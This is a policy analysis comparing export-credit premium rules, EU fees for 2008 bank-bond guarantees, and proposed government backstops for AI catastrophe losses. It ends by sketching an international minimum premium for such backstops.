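The 2019 *Global Policy* article on a possible new credit war found that OECD governments themselves had lost interest in restraint. If so, China was only part of the problem. Relative to their economies, some OECD members also use much more export credit than China does. The Climate Leadership Council's *EXIM's Competitiveness Gap and the Case for Reform* puts this ratio at six times the American level for China, 19 times for France and Germany, and 35 times for Italy. The council wants a more active EXIM, and large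 deals can distort such ratios, but the comparison makes it hard to blame the whole contest on China.

Developments since 2020 support parts of both accounts. As Hopewell's argument would predict, the Participants haven't brought China under any common minimum. Yet they still follow the Arrangement, and their credits under it have grown while China's remain well below their peak. It seems that China has limited what the rules can achieve but hasn't caused them to collapse.

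### Matching China and loosening the rules

Congress responded in 2019 by creating the China and Transformational Exports Program at the Ex-Im Bank. The programme is meant to offer American exporters terms "fully competitive" with China's and strengthen the US position in ten fields, including AI, semiconductors, wireless networks and renewable energy. It also relaxes the usual American content requirements, a change exporters have welcomed. The United States is still a Participant, so it can charge less than the minimum premium only when it matches a cheaper offer or uses another exception.

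The law sets a goal of reserving at least 20% of the agency's $135 billion total financing authority, or $27 billion, for the programme. Annual approvals rose from $101 million in fiscal 2020 to $3.06 billion in fiscal 2024, and were $2.97 billion in calendar 2025. Approvals from fiscal 2020 through calendar 2025 total about $9 billion, a third of the goal.

These figures don't measure how many orders the programme won away from China. A loan can qualify by supporting American leadership in one of the ten fields, and the 2025 total includes critical minerals and energy. Critics also think the agency has been too timid. Cruse, quoted in GTR's *US Exim urged to tackle content rules and staffing issues*, says the programme has too few resources and "very conservative policy tools".

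Matching also remains difficult when Chinese terms are secret. The programme could help by preparing attractive terms in advance, but cheap finance that matches no known rival offer would start to look like the undercutting the Arrangement forbids.

The 2023 reforms instead made the common rules themselves more generous, allowing longer loans and cutting premiums for weaker borrowers. This lets a Participant make a better offer without proving what China is charging, and it keeps the Participants on equal terms with each other.

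The drawback is that a lower common floor gives the concession to every borrower that qualifies, even when no Chinese company is bidding, whereas matching limits it to particular deals. If two European ECAs compete for a 15-year loan, each can charge less than before and neither gains an advantage. Their treasuries collect less for the same risk, which is a problem unless the old premium was too high.

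It isn't clear that the reform brought business back under the Arrangement. Total volumes have risen since 2023, but the Italian cruise ships and French nuclear project account for more than the entire increase in 2025. The nuclear project may have benefited from the longer terms. The cruise ships probably didn't, because governments had made the ship rules self-contained earlier in 2023 so that general reforms wouldn't automatically apply to ships.

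### The American agency's deadline

The Ex-Im Bank's authority to make new commitments expires on 31 December 2026. The China programme expires the same day (Legis1). On 1 December, Congress still hadn't decided whether to renew the bank's authority, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). A bill introduced by Senators Cramer and Warner in February would extend the agency's general authority to 2036, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

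Critics say the agency distorts private markets, puts taxpayers at risk and subsidises large companies. Its supporters point to the last interruption. A 2024 Stanford study, cited by The National, found that global sales at companies relying on the agency fell by 18% between 2015 and 2019, mainly because of lower exports. This suggests that official finance affects who gets the order, at least for companies that depend on it. It doesn't show that the orders were worth the risk to taxpayers, or that a lower premium would have won more of them.

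Most of that interruption came from a shortage of board members, not from the lapse in authority. In 2019 Congress provided for a temporary board if the agency lacks a quorum for 120 days (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A temporary board wouldn't help if the authority expired. Existing guarantees would remain in force, but the agency couldn't approve new ones. The United States would still belong to the Arrangement, but its agency couldn't match a rival's premium, so other governments would risk less by undercutting American exporters.

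## The European Union's minimum fees for state guarantees of banks

An export credit agency covers foreign buyers, usually one loan at a time. In autumn 2008, European governments had only weeks to price much larger guarantees for their own banks. These were true backstops, because a government that guarantees a bank's debts pays whatever the bank can't. A low guarantee fee, like a low export premium, could also help a country's firms take business from foreign rivals.

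### Ireland's guarantee and the pressure to match it

On 30 September 2008, two weeks after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Irish government said it would guarantee the deposits and most other debts of six banks. The Independent's *EC to investigate Ireland's €400bn bank safety net* puts the total at €400 billion, while EUobserver puts it at €440 billion. Either figure was more than twice Ireland's annual output.

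The Irish government was trying to stop a run on its banks, not to attract foreign money. According to EUobserver, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) had told the Irish finance minister the weekend before to save the banks at all costs. But the guarantee also gave Irish banks an advantage over banks in neighbouring countries. A saver in London could now choose between a British bank, where deposits were insured up to £35,000, and an Irish bank, where they were guaranteed without limit.

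Allied Irish Bank, which held £12 billion of British deposits, reported a surge of enquiries, according to MercoPress (2008). elEconomista's *Savings are flowing to Irish accounts* noted that the guarantee covered savings accounts at the British Post Office because Bank of Ireland ran them. An online survey in The Irish Times' *British money set to be lured by guarantee of Irish banks* found that the Irish offer tempted a third of people opening accounts in the first two days of October. These reports don't show how much money moved, and the head of the British Bankers' Association expected only "a bit of flow". But the guarantee also covered bonds and wholesale deposits, and large investors can move their money faster than savers.

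Other governments could match the guarantee or try to stop it, and British banks wanted both. Their association complained formally to the Irish government, while the industry pressed the prime minister, Gordon Brown, for a similar promise. Brown's spokesman backed an inquiry by the European Commission. Within a week, the Greek, German and Danish governments had made their own promises to depositors. If every country made such promises, every government would carry more risk and no country's banks would gain much, unless savers trusted some governments more than others.

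### Approval and recovery

The Commission could intervene because EU law generally forbids governments to favour particular firms in ways that distort trade between member states. A government that wants to give such state aid must notify the Commission and wait for approval. If it goes ahead without approval and the Commission finds the aid incompatible with the single market, the Commission can order the government to recover the aid from the firm, with interest, a legal power that the Arrangement does not provide. For an underpriced guarantee, the aid recovered would be roughly the shortfall in the fee.

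Ireland announced its guarantee before notifying the European Commission, which negotiated over the terms rather than trying to cancel it. According to the Commission's *Commission approves revised Irish support scheme for financial institutions*, Ireland submitted a final version on 12 October with a time limit, a fair fee and safeguards against abuse. This version was open to any bank important to the Irish economy, whatever its nationality. The Commission approved it the next day. The United Kingdom also notified its package on 12 October, and the Commission's *Financial Support Measures to the Banking Industry in the UK* (2008) is dated 13 October.

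Prior approval was of limited use because savers reacted to the announcement, before the Commission had decided anything. Cancelling the guarantee in the middle of a panic might also have caused the run that the guarantee was meant to prevent. The Commission therefore probably had real influence only over the terms.

In its general guidance, *The application of State aid rules to measures taken in relation to financial institutions* (2008), the European Commission asked for fees as close as possible to a market price, but admitted that there were no comparable guarantees on which to base one. Besides charging fees, governments could limit a guaranteed bank's growth or stop it from advertising the guarantee, and they had to review their schemes every six months.

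### The 2008 formula

On 12 October, euro area leaders agreed in Paris that governments could guarantee new bank bonds of up to five years. Eight days later, the ECB's *Recommendations of the Governing Council* (2008) proposed a common price. For debt of more than one year, it was:

```
yearly fee = the lower of: the bank's median CDS spread
                           the median CDS spread for its credit rating
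             + 50 basis points
```

The ECB took the median of five-year credit default swap (CDS) spreads between 1 January 2007 and 31 August 2008. It then added 50 basis points (0.5%) to cover running costs and help keep competition fair. Debt of a year or less carried a flat fee of 50 basis points, because five-year swaps are a poor measure of short-term risk.

The Italian bank UniCredit had a median spread of 44 basis points, so its minimum fee was 44 + 50 = 94 basis points, or €9.4 million a year on a €1 billion bond.

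The ECB chose this period, which ended just before Lehman's collapse, to reduce the effect of the extreme prices that followed. This kept the fees affordable, but it meant governments charged pre-Lehman prices for risks they took on in a crisis. In April 2009, investors demanded 190 basis points above the swap rate to hold an unguaranteed three-year UniCredit bond.

The formula was also lenient to the weakest banks. A bank that investors thought much riskier than others with its rating paid only the median for that rating. The ECB had too little data on banks rated BBB, so the lowest class it used was A. A bank with neither a rating nor a CDS spread started from the A price too, though its supervisor could adjust that price.

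The ECB could only recommend these fees. They became a minimum in practice because the Commission used the formula when it decided whether to approve a guarantee scheme. The formula didn't cover deposits, where the contest with Ireland had begun. EU governments separately raised the minimum level of deposit insurance, and later fixed coverage at €100,000 in every member state.

### What the banks paid

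Levy and Zaghini (2010), in *The pricing of government-guaranteed bank bonds*, report the following fees, in basis points a year.

| Guarantor | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| France | 51–56 | 53 |
| Sweden | 75–83 | 78 |
| Netherlands | 73–93 | 85 |
| Germany | 68–95 | 91 |
| Portugal | 96–101 | 99 |
| Austria | 92–123 | 102 |
| Spain | 89–130 | 107 |
| United Kingdom | 95–150 | 114 |

The averages are fairly close, except for France's. French banks had to provide collateral, and the ECB allowed a lower fee for guarantees backed by collateral. Fees varied only slightly with each bank's own risk, because most large banks had looked safe for much of the reference period.

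Besides the fee, a bank had to pay interest to the investors who bought its guaranteed bonds. Three Portuguese banks, rated A or A+, paid 90 to 100 basis points above the swap rate. Three German banks, one rated A and two BBB+, paid less than 20 basis points above it. If each bank also paid its country's average fee, the total above the swap rate was at least 189 basis points for the Portuguese banks and less than 111 for the German banks. On a €1 billion bond, the Portuguese banks would have paid at least €7.8 million a year more, despite their generally higher ratings.

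Investors had good reason to make this distinction, because they would depend on the government if a guaranteed bank failed, and Portugal had a lower credit rating than Germany. Portuguese banks were paying about the same fee as German banks for a less valuable guarantee. The OECD's premium rules are meant to avoid this problem by charging more for better cover, but the 2008 formula did not account for the guarantor's strength.

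Levy and Zaghini found the same pattern in 512 guaranteed bonds from 13 months of the crisis. Their model estimates how much each of several advantages reduced the interest spread, such as an AAA-rated guarantor or a low CDS spread for the bank. Together, these advantages reduced the spread by 129 basis points. The guarantor and its scheme accounted for about 80 of these, and the bank's own risk for only 13. The model explains 28% of the variation between bonds, so the exact shares are uncertain.

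*Public Guarantees on Bank Bonds* (Grande, Levy and colleagues, 2011) found a similar result for 2009, although the two studies share authors and much of their data. Among 215 bonds that banks sold that year without a guarantee, the state's creditworthiness accounted for only 9% of the modelled difference in spreads, compared with almost half for guaranteed bonds. This suggests that the bank's nationality mattered so much because of the guarantees themselves, and not just because of the general troubles of weaker countries.

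No Italian bank used its government's scheme. Grande and colleagues attribute this mainly to Italy's weak credit, which left the guarantee worth little more than its fee. Italy also charged an extra 50 basis points on bonds of two years or more, which raised UniCredit's fee from 94 to 144 basis points. Levy and Zaghini estimate that a guaranteed bond would have cost the bank 201 to 218 basis points in total, more than the 190 it paid without a guarantee. At the common minimum fee, that estimate would fall to 151 to 168, making the guarantee worth buying. Italy's decision to charge more than the minimum therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its weak credit.

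Elsewhere, the guarantees often still subsidized banks after the fee. Levy and Zaghini compared guaranteed bonds with similar unguaranteed ones from the same banks. Over the life of the bonds, three large British banks saved about 1.4% of the amount they issued, and three Dutch banks 3.6%. The six largest American issuers, which paid a flat fee of 100 basis points, saved 10.5%. That fee was only slightly below the British average, so differences in fees can't explain most of the gap.

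Governments rarely had to pay out on the bonds. By late 2011, Grande and colleagues knew of only two cases, one in Portugal and one in Denmark. The fees look more than adequate when judged against these payouts alone, but governments also spent heavily to keep guaranteed banks from failing. Ireland put about €64 billion into its banks, none of which counts as a guarantee payment.

### The 2011 revision

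The Commission raised the fees from July 2010 to reflect each bank's risk better. By 2011, investors doubted some governments as well as their banks, and the Commission replaced the formula for bonds issued from 1 January 2012. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the application, from 1 January 2012, of State aid rules* (2011) sets this minimum for debt of a year or more:

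```
yearly fee = 40 basis points × (1 + ½ × A/B + ½ × C/D)
```

Each letter stands for a median five-year CDS spread over the three years ending a month before the bond's issue. The values below are invented.

| Term | Whose spread it is | Example, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bank | 300 |
| B | An index of large European financial firms | 200 |
| C | All member states | 150 |
| D | The state giving the guarantee | 300 |

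1. The bank is 1.5 times as risky as the index, and half of 1.5 is 0.75.
2. The typical member state is half as risky as the guarantor, and half of 0.5 is 0.25.
3. The fee is 40 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 80 basis points, or €8 million a year on a €1 billion bond.

If a much safer state with a spread of 75 basis points guaranteed the same bank, C/D would be 2 and the fee would rise to 110 basis points. The bank would pay €3 million a year more for a better guarantee. This corrects the main fault of the 2008 formula, but only partly for banks in the weakest states, because a bank's fee can't fall more than 20 basis points below what it would pay in a typical member state, however risky its guarantor.

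Under the new formula, the fee depends less on the bank's own risk. If the CDS spread of the bank in the example rose by another 100 basis points, its fee would rise by only 10. Under the 2008 formula, the fee would have risen by the full 100, unless it reached the median for the bank's rating.

The formula also measures only relative risk. A bank as risky as the index, with a typical state behind it, always pays 80 basis points. If every bank's spread doubled, A/B and the fee would stay the same, although governments would be taking on much more risk. In the Knaepen Package's terms, the formula promotes convergence more than adequacy. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the formula to be more favourable to banks overall.

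The Commission also tightened its checks. A government had to give an indicative fee for every eligible bank when it notified a scheme, and it had to report the actual fee within three months of each bond issue.

A fee formula could not make a weak government's guarantee worth more. Grande and colleagues noted that several euro area states had become riskier than their banks, so guarantees from those states were worth almost nothing. A joint European guarantee would have solved this, but they thought one was highly unlikely because stronger states would have subsidised weaker ones.

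European governments had a common minimum fee for guaranteeing new bank bonds within three weeks of Ireland's announcement. The Commission could already block or reverse state aid, so they didn't have to create an enforcer, and the credit default swap market had been pricing the default risk of large banks for years.

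## Government backstops for AI catastrophe losses and the incentive to underprice them

The European bank guarantees protected investors who had chosen to lend to a bank, whereas a backstop for AI catastrophes would mostly protect people who had never dealt with the developer. Suppose an AI agent disables a power grid, or a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, and courts hold the developer liable. The victims' losses could exceed the developer's insurance and assets, and the state would pay some of the difference.

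Insurers call this arrangement a tower because each layer of cover starts where the one below it stops. The sums in this example are invented.

| Layer | Who pays | Part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The developer | The first $1 billion |
| Private cover | Insurers, or a pool of developers | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| State cover | The government | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Above the tower | The developer until it goes bankrupt, then the victims | Everything over $100 billion |

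After a $40 billion loss, the developer would pay $1 billion, private insurance $9 billion and the state $30 billion. After a $200 billion loss, the state would pay its full $90 billion. The developer would owe another $100 billion and might not be able to pay it.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think private markets could absorb catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They regard losses above $50 billion as all but uninsurable by conventional insurers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover.)

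A guarantee of data-centre debt pays lenders if a data centre earns too little, even if no AI system ever harms anyone, so it resembles an export credit more than accident insurance. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government might back the financing of AI chips. A day later the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. Lenders also want cover for fires, floods and cyberattacks at the sites, but neither this cover nor a debt guarantee would compensate the victims of an AI accident. According to Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, insurers have considered raising up to $1 billion for a single site or group of sites through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

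### What private insurers cover in late 2026

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the study. The private layer in the example is 30 times as large as OpenAI's cover. Policies written specifically for AI usually have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

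The head of the AI insurer Testudo says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

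The main obstacle is that many claims could arrive together. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports an executive at the broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. An insurer relies on most of its customers having a good year when a few have a bad one, and customers who share a model are more likely to have a bad year together. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling similarly thinks insurers can manage errors with clear causes and limited losses, but will struggle with failures that hit many organisations simultaneously.

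Insurers are also preparing to remove AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 have filed for the right to exclude it, and American state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Some may never use the right, and AIG says it has no current plans to. For now, most policies neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, which nobody priced with AI in mind.

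The shortage may ease. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Their optimism is easier to accept for everyday errors, which will soon produce a record of losses, than for the catastrophic losses the state would cover.

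### Who wants a state backstop

No government appears to have enacted a backstop for AI accidents. Some older schemes might pay after an AI-assisted attack. The American terrorism insurance programme applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, and Britain's Pool Re covers physical damage from cyber terrorism, but neither would cover an accident.

In the United States, the political argument has been more about liability than insurance. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. His claim was partly fair, since OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain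 safety conversations. Unlike a backstop, an exemption could leave victims without any compensation.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, the administration's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Congress is unlikely to settle the question soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

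Support for state cover comes mostly from researchers and people in the industry. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but phase it in, because nobody could calibrate it without loss data. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort, although he didn't expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear plants.

A backstop can have a cost even if it never pays out. The European bank guarantees rarely paid out, but they still lowered banks' borrowing costs, because governments were carrying risk that investors would otherwise have charged for. CSIS is therefore not quite right that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists about private insurance are correct and it never pays out.

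### How the proposals would price it

The most detailed pricing scheme comes from Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a critical industry, so it already carries the risk and should charge for it. Any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run:

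1. A government agency estimates the damage from various disasters.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps once a year, it asks independent experts and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size.
3. It turns the answers into a scale of fees that depends on computing power.

If the survey put the chance of a $200 billion disaster from a new model at 1 in 1,000, the fee for that scenario would be about $200 million.

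To encourage honest answers, the agency would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays a bonus for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of their peers to answer "1 in 1,000" and 25% do, that answer earns a bonus. Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. To prevent this, Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own estimates when calculating its fee, so that each developer's answers affect only what its competitors pay.

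The bonus rewards honest estimates, but experts can still get them wrong, and a few years without a disaster wouldn't show whether 1 in 1,000 was the right figure. Trout also concedes that no government could pay after an existential catastrophe. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous projects.

Other proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage under the act: private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the reactor owners together cover about another $13 billion, and the government is the third layer. For large reactors, however, the law now caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers and leaves Congress to decide what more to pay.

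CSIS suggests similar layers for AI, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions and federal cover above that. The pool would be harder to run than the nuclear one, in which reactor owners pay their share only after an accident. Splitting $13 billion among five AI developers instead of 100 reactors would raise each share from $130 million to $2.6 billion, and the developers would owe it just when investors might be fleeing the whole industry. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a standing mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that could collect money in advance.

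Neither CSIS nor Trout and colleagues offer a formula for the state's premium. Trout and colleagues say the government could demand premium contributions, security measures and transparency in return for its promise. They warn against copying the terrorism programme, which charges insurers nothing in advance. They call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

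Even a scheme that charges a premium can charge almost nothing. Before the reactor owners' pool took over, the American government covered up to $500 million per nuclear accident for a yearly fee of $30 per megawatt of heat output. A 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. At that rate, the government would break even only if a full payout happened no more than once in about 5,500 years of operation. As Trout points out, the fee depended only on the reactor's size, so it gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

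The nuclear scheme has nevertheless earned the government a modest profit, because no accident has exhausted the private layer. Catastrophe premiums are generally hard to judge on their record, because almost any premium looks high enough until a catastrophe happens.

### Ways to undercharge

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss and a 0.2% chance of causing a $200 billion loss. Under the tower above, the state would pay $10 billion of the smaller loss and $90 billion of the larger one. The state's expected cost each year is $100 million plus $180 million, so the break-even annual premium is $280 million.

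A government that wanted to help the developer could do any of the following. The figures assume that private insurers charge only their expected losses and that the developer has at least $100 billion of its own to lose once the tower has paid out.

| What the government does | Gain to the developer, $ million a year | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charges half the break-even premium | 140 | Taxpayers |
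| Charges nothing | 280 | Taxpayers |
| Covers losses up to $200 billion for the same premium | 200 | Taxpayers |
| Starts paying at $5 billion for the same premium | 60 | Taxpayers |
| Caps the developer's liability at $100 billion | 200 | Victims |
| Offers no scheme, but has a 50% chance of paying for the same layer anyway | 140 | Taxpayers |

The cap is worth $200 million a year to the developer because it removes a 0.2% annual chance of owing $100 billion. Cutting the premium from $280 million to $80 million would help the developer just as much. A government could therefore charge the full break-even premium while giving the developer the equivalent of a 71% discount, and the cap would never appear in its budget.

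The value of a cap depends on the assets the developer could lose. If the developer had only $30 billion left after the insurance tower paid out, bankruptcy would limit its liability anyway, and the cap would be worth $60 million a year.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a cap on developers' liability. Trout argues that if the law sets the cap well above what a developer could pay and requires insurance up to that amount, victims would probably recover more than they would from a bankrupt company with unlimited liability. Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care.

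This is a good argument for companies that can't pay. It is weaker for a developer with several hundred billion dollars of its own, because a $200 billion cap would protect its shareholders at the victims' expense. And if training powerful models is dangerous, doing less of it might be good.

A liability cap can also end up far too low. The Price-Anderson Act sets its cap at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Judging by OpenAI's reported insurance cover, the same rule would limit an AI developer's liability to about $300 million, unless the law also created an industry pool.

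An expected rescue is the hardest of these to measure because it appears in no law or budget. Lenders may charge a developer less interest because they think the government would never let it fail. They may believe this even if the government has decided nothing or denies that it would help.

Undercharging also makes safety work less worthwhile for the developer. Suppose a programme costing $120 million a year would halve the chance of the $200 billion loss, preventing $200 million of expected losses a year. The programme is worth doing, but whether the developer would pay for it depends on the terms of its cover.

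| Terms | Developer's saving, $ million a year | Is it worth $120 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Premium falls with risk, no liability cap | 200 | Yes |
| Premium falls with risk, $100 billion cap | 100 | No |
| Fixed premium, no cap | 110 | No |
| Fixed premium, $100 billion cap | 10 | No |

A fixed premium of $280 million would cover the state's expected cost but still discourage the programme. For safety, making the premium respond to the developer's actions matters at least as much as setting it high enough on average.

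### Would governments undercut each other?

In export credit, a lower premium can win a specific order from a rival. Government cover for AI catastrophe losses involves no such contest for orders, but cheap cover might attract a developer's headquarters, reduce the return its investors demand, or let the developer spend less on safety and release models sooner. These effects would be slower than winning an export order and harder for a rival government to see.

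Moving to a country with a liability cap would give a developer only part of the cap's benefit. Courts in the EU generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so an American cap wouldn't normally protect a developer sued in Germany by German victims, though they might struggle to collect from its American assets. State cover would protect the developer more widely if it paid foreign claims, but taxpayers might object. Developers also need staff, chips and electricity, and governments can compete for developers more directly with tax breaks or faster permits for data centres.

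Governments could still race to underprice backstops even if no company would relocate for a lower price. The leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, and each government could cut its own companies' costs to help them keep up with the other's. CSIS calls AI insurance "a form of AI industrial policy" and contrasts American insurers' retreat with China's approach. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for technology companies, which include AI as a priority and plans for a national system of risk reserves.

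But the Chinese AI insurance policies that CSIS describes cover claims over matters such as intellectual property and reputation, not catastrophes. The guidelines show that China uses insurance to promote AI, but not that it sells catastrophe cover below cost. American companies could still cite the guidelines when asking for help.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation among the possible results of state-supported compensation. The best precedent for such a race is probably Ireland's bank guarantee, which other governments soon matched with their own. But those governments were under pressure because savers could move their money in a day, and AI developers could not easily create the same pressure.

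Governments can also underprice cover without any foreign rival. The United States charges no premium for its terrorism backstop, although it was not competing with other countries for New York's office towers. The pressure to underprice can come from insurance buyers. When American officials considered a backstop for cyber insurance, an association of corporate risk managers asked for one that included every sector of the economy. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* interprets this as a request for a subsidy that would make insurance cheaper for the association's members. Lloyd's of London, whose insurers sell cyber cover, wanted a narrow backstop.

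Governments are not yet competing on the price of AI catastrophe cover, because there is no scheme for a rival to undercut. If cheap cover appears, it will be hard to tell whether foreign competition or domestic lobbying produced it.

### Small premiums and large tails

The premiums may be too small to start a race. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend about 0.6% of it on a $280 million premium. Five such developers would together pay $1.4 billion, compared with the roughly $400 billion a year that technology companies will spend on AI infrastructure, according to a projection cited by Trout and colleagues. Halving the premium would save each developer $140 million, which gives it little reason to change countries.

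Developers also operate with almost no catastrophe cover today, so even a fair premium would add to their costs unless the cover cut their financing costs by more than the premium. A government that only wanted to help developers could leave the current arrangement in place.

But these sums depend on the assumed 0.2% chance of a $200 billion loss. At 2%, the break-even premium would be $1.9 billion a year and the liability cap would be worth another $2 billion, together almost 8% of the developer's revenue. Losses could also be much larger. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. If a developer's models had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costly, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year.

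Bankruptcy weakens this reply because no developer could pay $10 trillion. Most of that loss would fall on the victims or the state, whatever the law said about liability. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so only part of the uncapped tail matters to the developer, although all of it matters to society. The part that matters to the developer grows as the company becomes richer.

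Compulsory cover would change this, because developers would have to pay in advance for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise let them ignore. The alternatives to state cover would also be expensive. Buyers of catastrophe bonds must put up the whole sum at the start. If they wanted a return five percentage points above a safe investment, $90 billion of cover would cost $4.5 billion a year, 16 times the state's expected cost of $280 million. A government selling the same cover at its expected cost would save its developer $4.2 billion a year compared with a rival that had to buy privately. That advantage is more than 8% of revenue, even though the state charges enough to break even.

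Governments are therefore unlikely to compete on premiums while catastrophe cover remains voluntary. They are more likely to compete through liability caps and unspoken promises of rescue, which require no spending until something goes wrong. If several governments made developers buy cover with high limits, premiums would become large enough for governments to gain by undercutting one another.

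## Whether a minimum premium could work for AI backstops

If governments began selling their AI developers large amounts of catastrophe cover, they could copy the export credit rules and agree on a minimum premium. No government, insurer or researcher appears to have published a proposal for one. Trout's fee for training runs and CSIS's layers of cover are each designed for a single country and would not stop another country from charging less. The rule sketched below is new. It follows the Arrangement where possible, and its dollar figures are invented.

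### A sketch of the rule

| Part | In export credit | For AI backstops |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One loan | One developer for one year |
| Risk class | Country and buyer | System and developer |
| Amount covered | A share of the loan | A layer of losses, such as $10 billion to $110 billion |
| Minimum rate | Agreed formula | Agreed yearly rate for each class and layer |
| Discounts | Capped, for security and other protections | Capped, for audited safety measures |
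| Notification | Before loans with certain features | Before every sale of cover |
| Matching | Allowed | Not allowed among members |

**Unit of exposure.** Trout would charge for each training run, which is easy to count. But a model can cause a loss years after training, when it may have new tools and many more users. Charging for each year of the developer's operations fits the state's promise better. The rule would have to treat a corporate group as one developer, or a company could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with little cover. It would also need a limit for each event, because if one flaw hit five developers at once, five promises of $100 billion could produce a bill of $500 billion.

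The risk class would have two grades, one for what the system can do, such as how well it can attack computer networks, and one for how well the developer secures and controls it. The aircraft agreement's common list of buyer grades, which members can challenge, is a better model than the general export rules, under which each agency grades buyers itself. But governments would have more reason to be generous than export credit agencies do, because they would be grading their own national champions rather than foreign customers.

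A single minimum rate can't suit both the bottom and the top of a layer, because losses reach the bottom more often. The break-even premium in the earlier example was $280 million for $90 billion of cover, or 0.31%. Either of the example's two disasters would use up the first $10 billion of that cover, and the chance of one or the other is 1.2% a year, so the break-even premium for that part alone is $120 million. Under a uniform minimum of 0.31%, a government could sell it for $31 million.

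The formula for the **minimum rate** could follow the actuarial part of the export credit rules for rich countries. It would multiply the yearly chance of a loss by the state's expected payment, then add a fifth for other costs (left out of the examples below). The export credit rules also set a fixed minimum of 0.15% a year, however safe the borrower. On a $100 billion layer, that would be $150 million a year.

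Discounts would reward safer systems, but a government could hide a subsidy in a generous discount. The OECD note gives a 25% limit on discounts for security in rich countries, which would be slightly too low here. The safety programme in the earlier example, which halved the chance of the $200 billion loss, would cut the state's expected cost by $90 million, or 32%.

**Notification** should be easier than in export credit, because a backstop would probably need a law or a formal contract, and governments would sell a handful a year instead of making thousands of loans. Members could require a month's notice of every sale, stating the premium, the grades and any cap on the developer's liability. Some of the evidence behind a grade would have to stay secret, since no government will tell its rivals exactly how a model could help someone attack a power grid.

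An export credit agency that matches a rival's below-minimum premium does so to save one order, and the minimum still applies to the next. An AI backstop would cover everything the developer did for a year or more, so a matched premium would replace the floor for that whole period. Members of an AI backstop agreement should therefore follow the aircraft agreement, in which a Participant that undercuts another faces consultations. If those consultations failed, the members would need some other penalty.

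### Why honest estimates could differ a hundredfold

Suppose the state covers a $100 billion layer and any catastrophe uses all of it. The break-even premium then depends only on how likely a catastrophe is.

| Yearly chance of a full payout | Break-even premium |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

In export credit, moving a country from category 4 to category 5 raises the minimum premium for its government from 6.40% to 8.73% on the standard loan used earlier, an increase of about 36%. Two agencies that disagreed by one category would therefore quote broadly similar prices. Across the whole scale, from category 1 to category 7, the premium rises only about tenfold.

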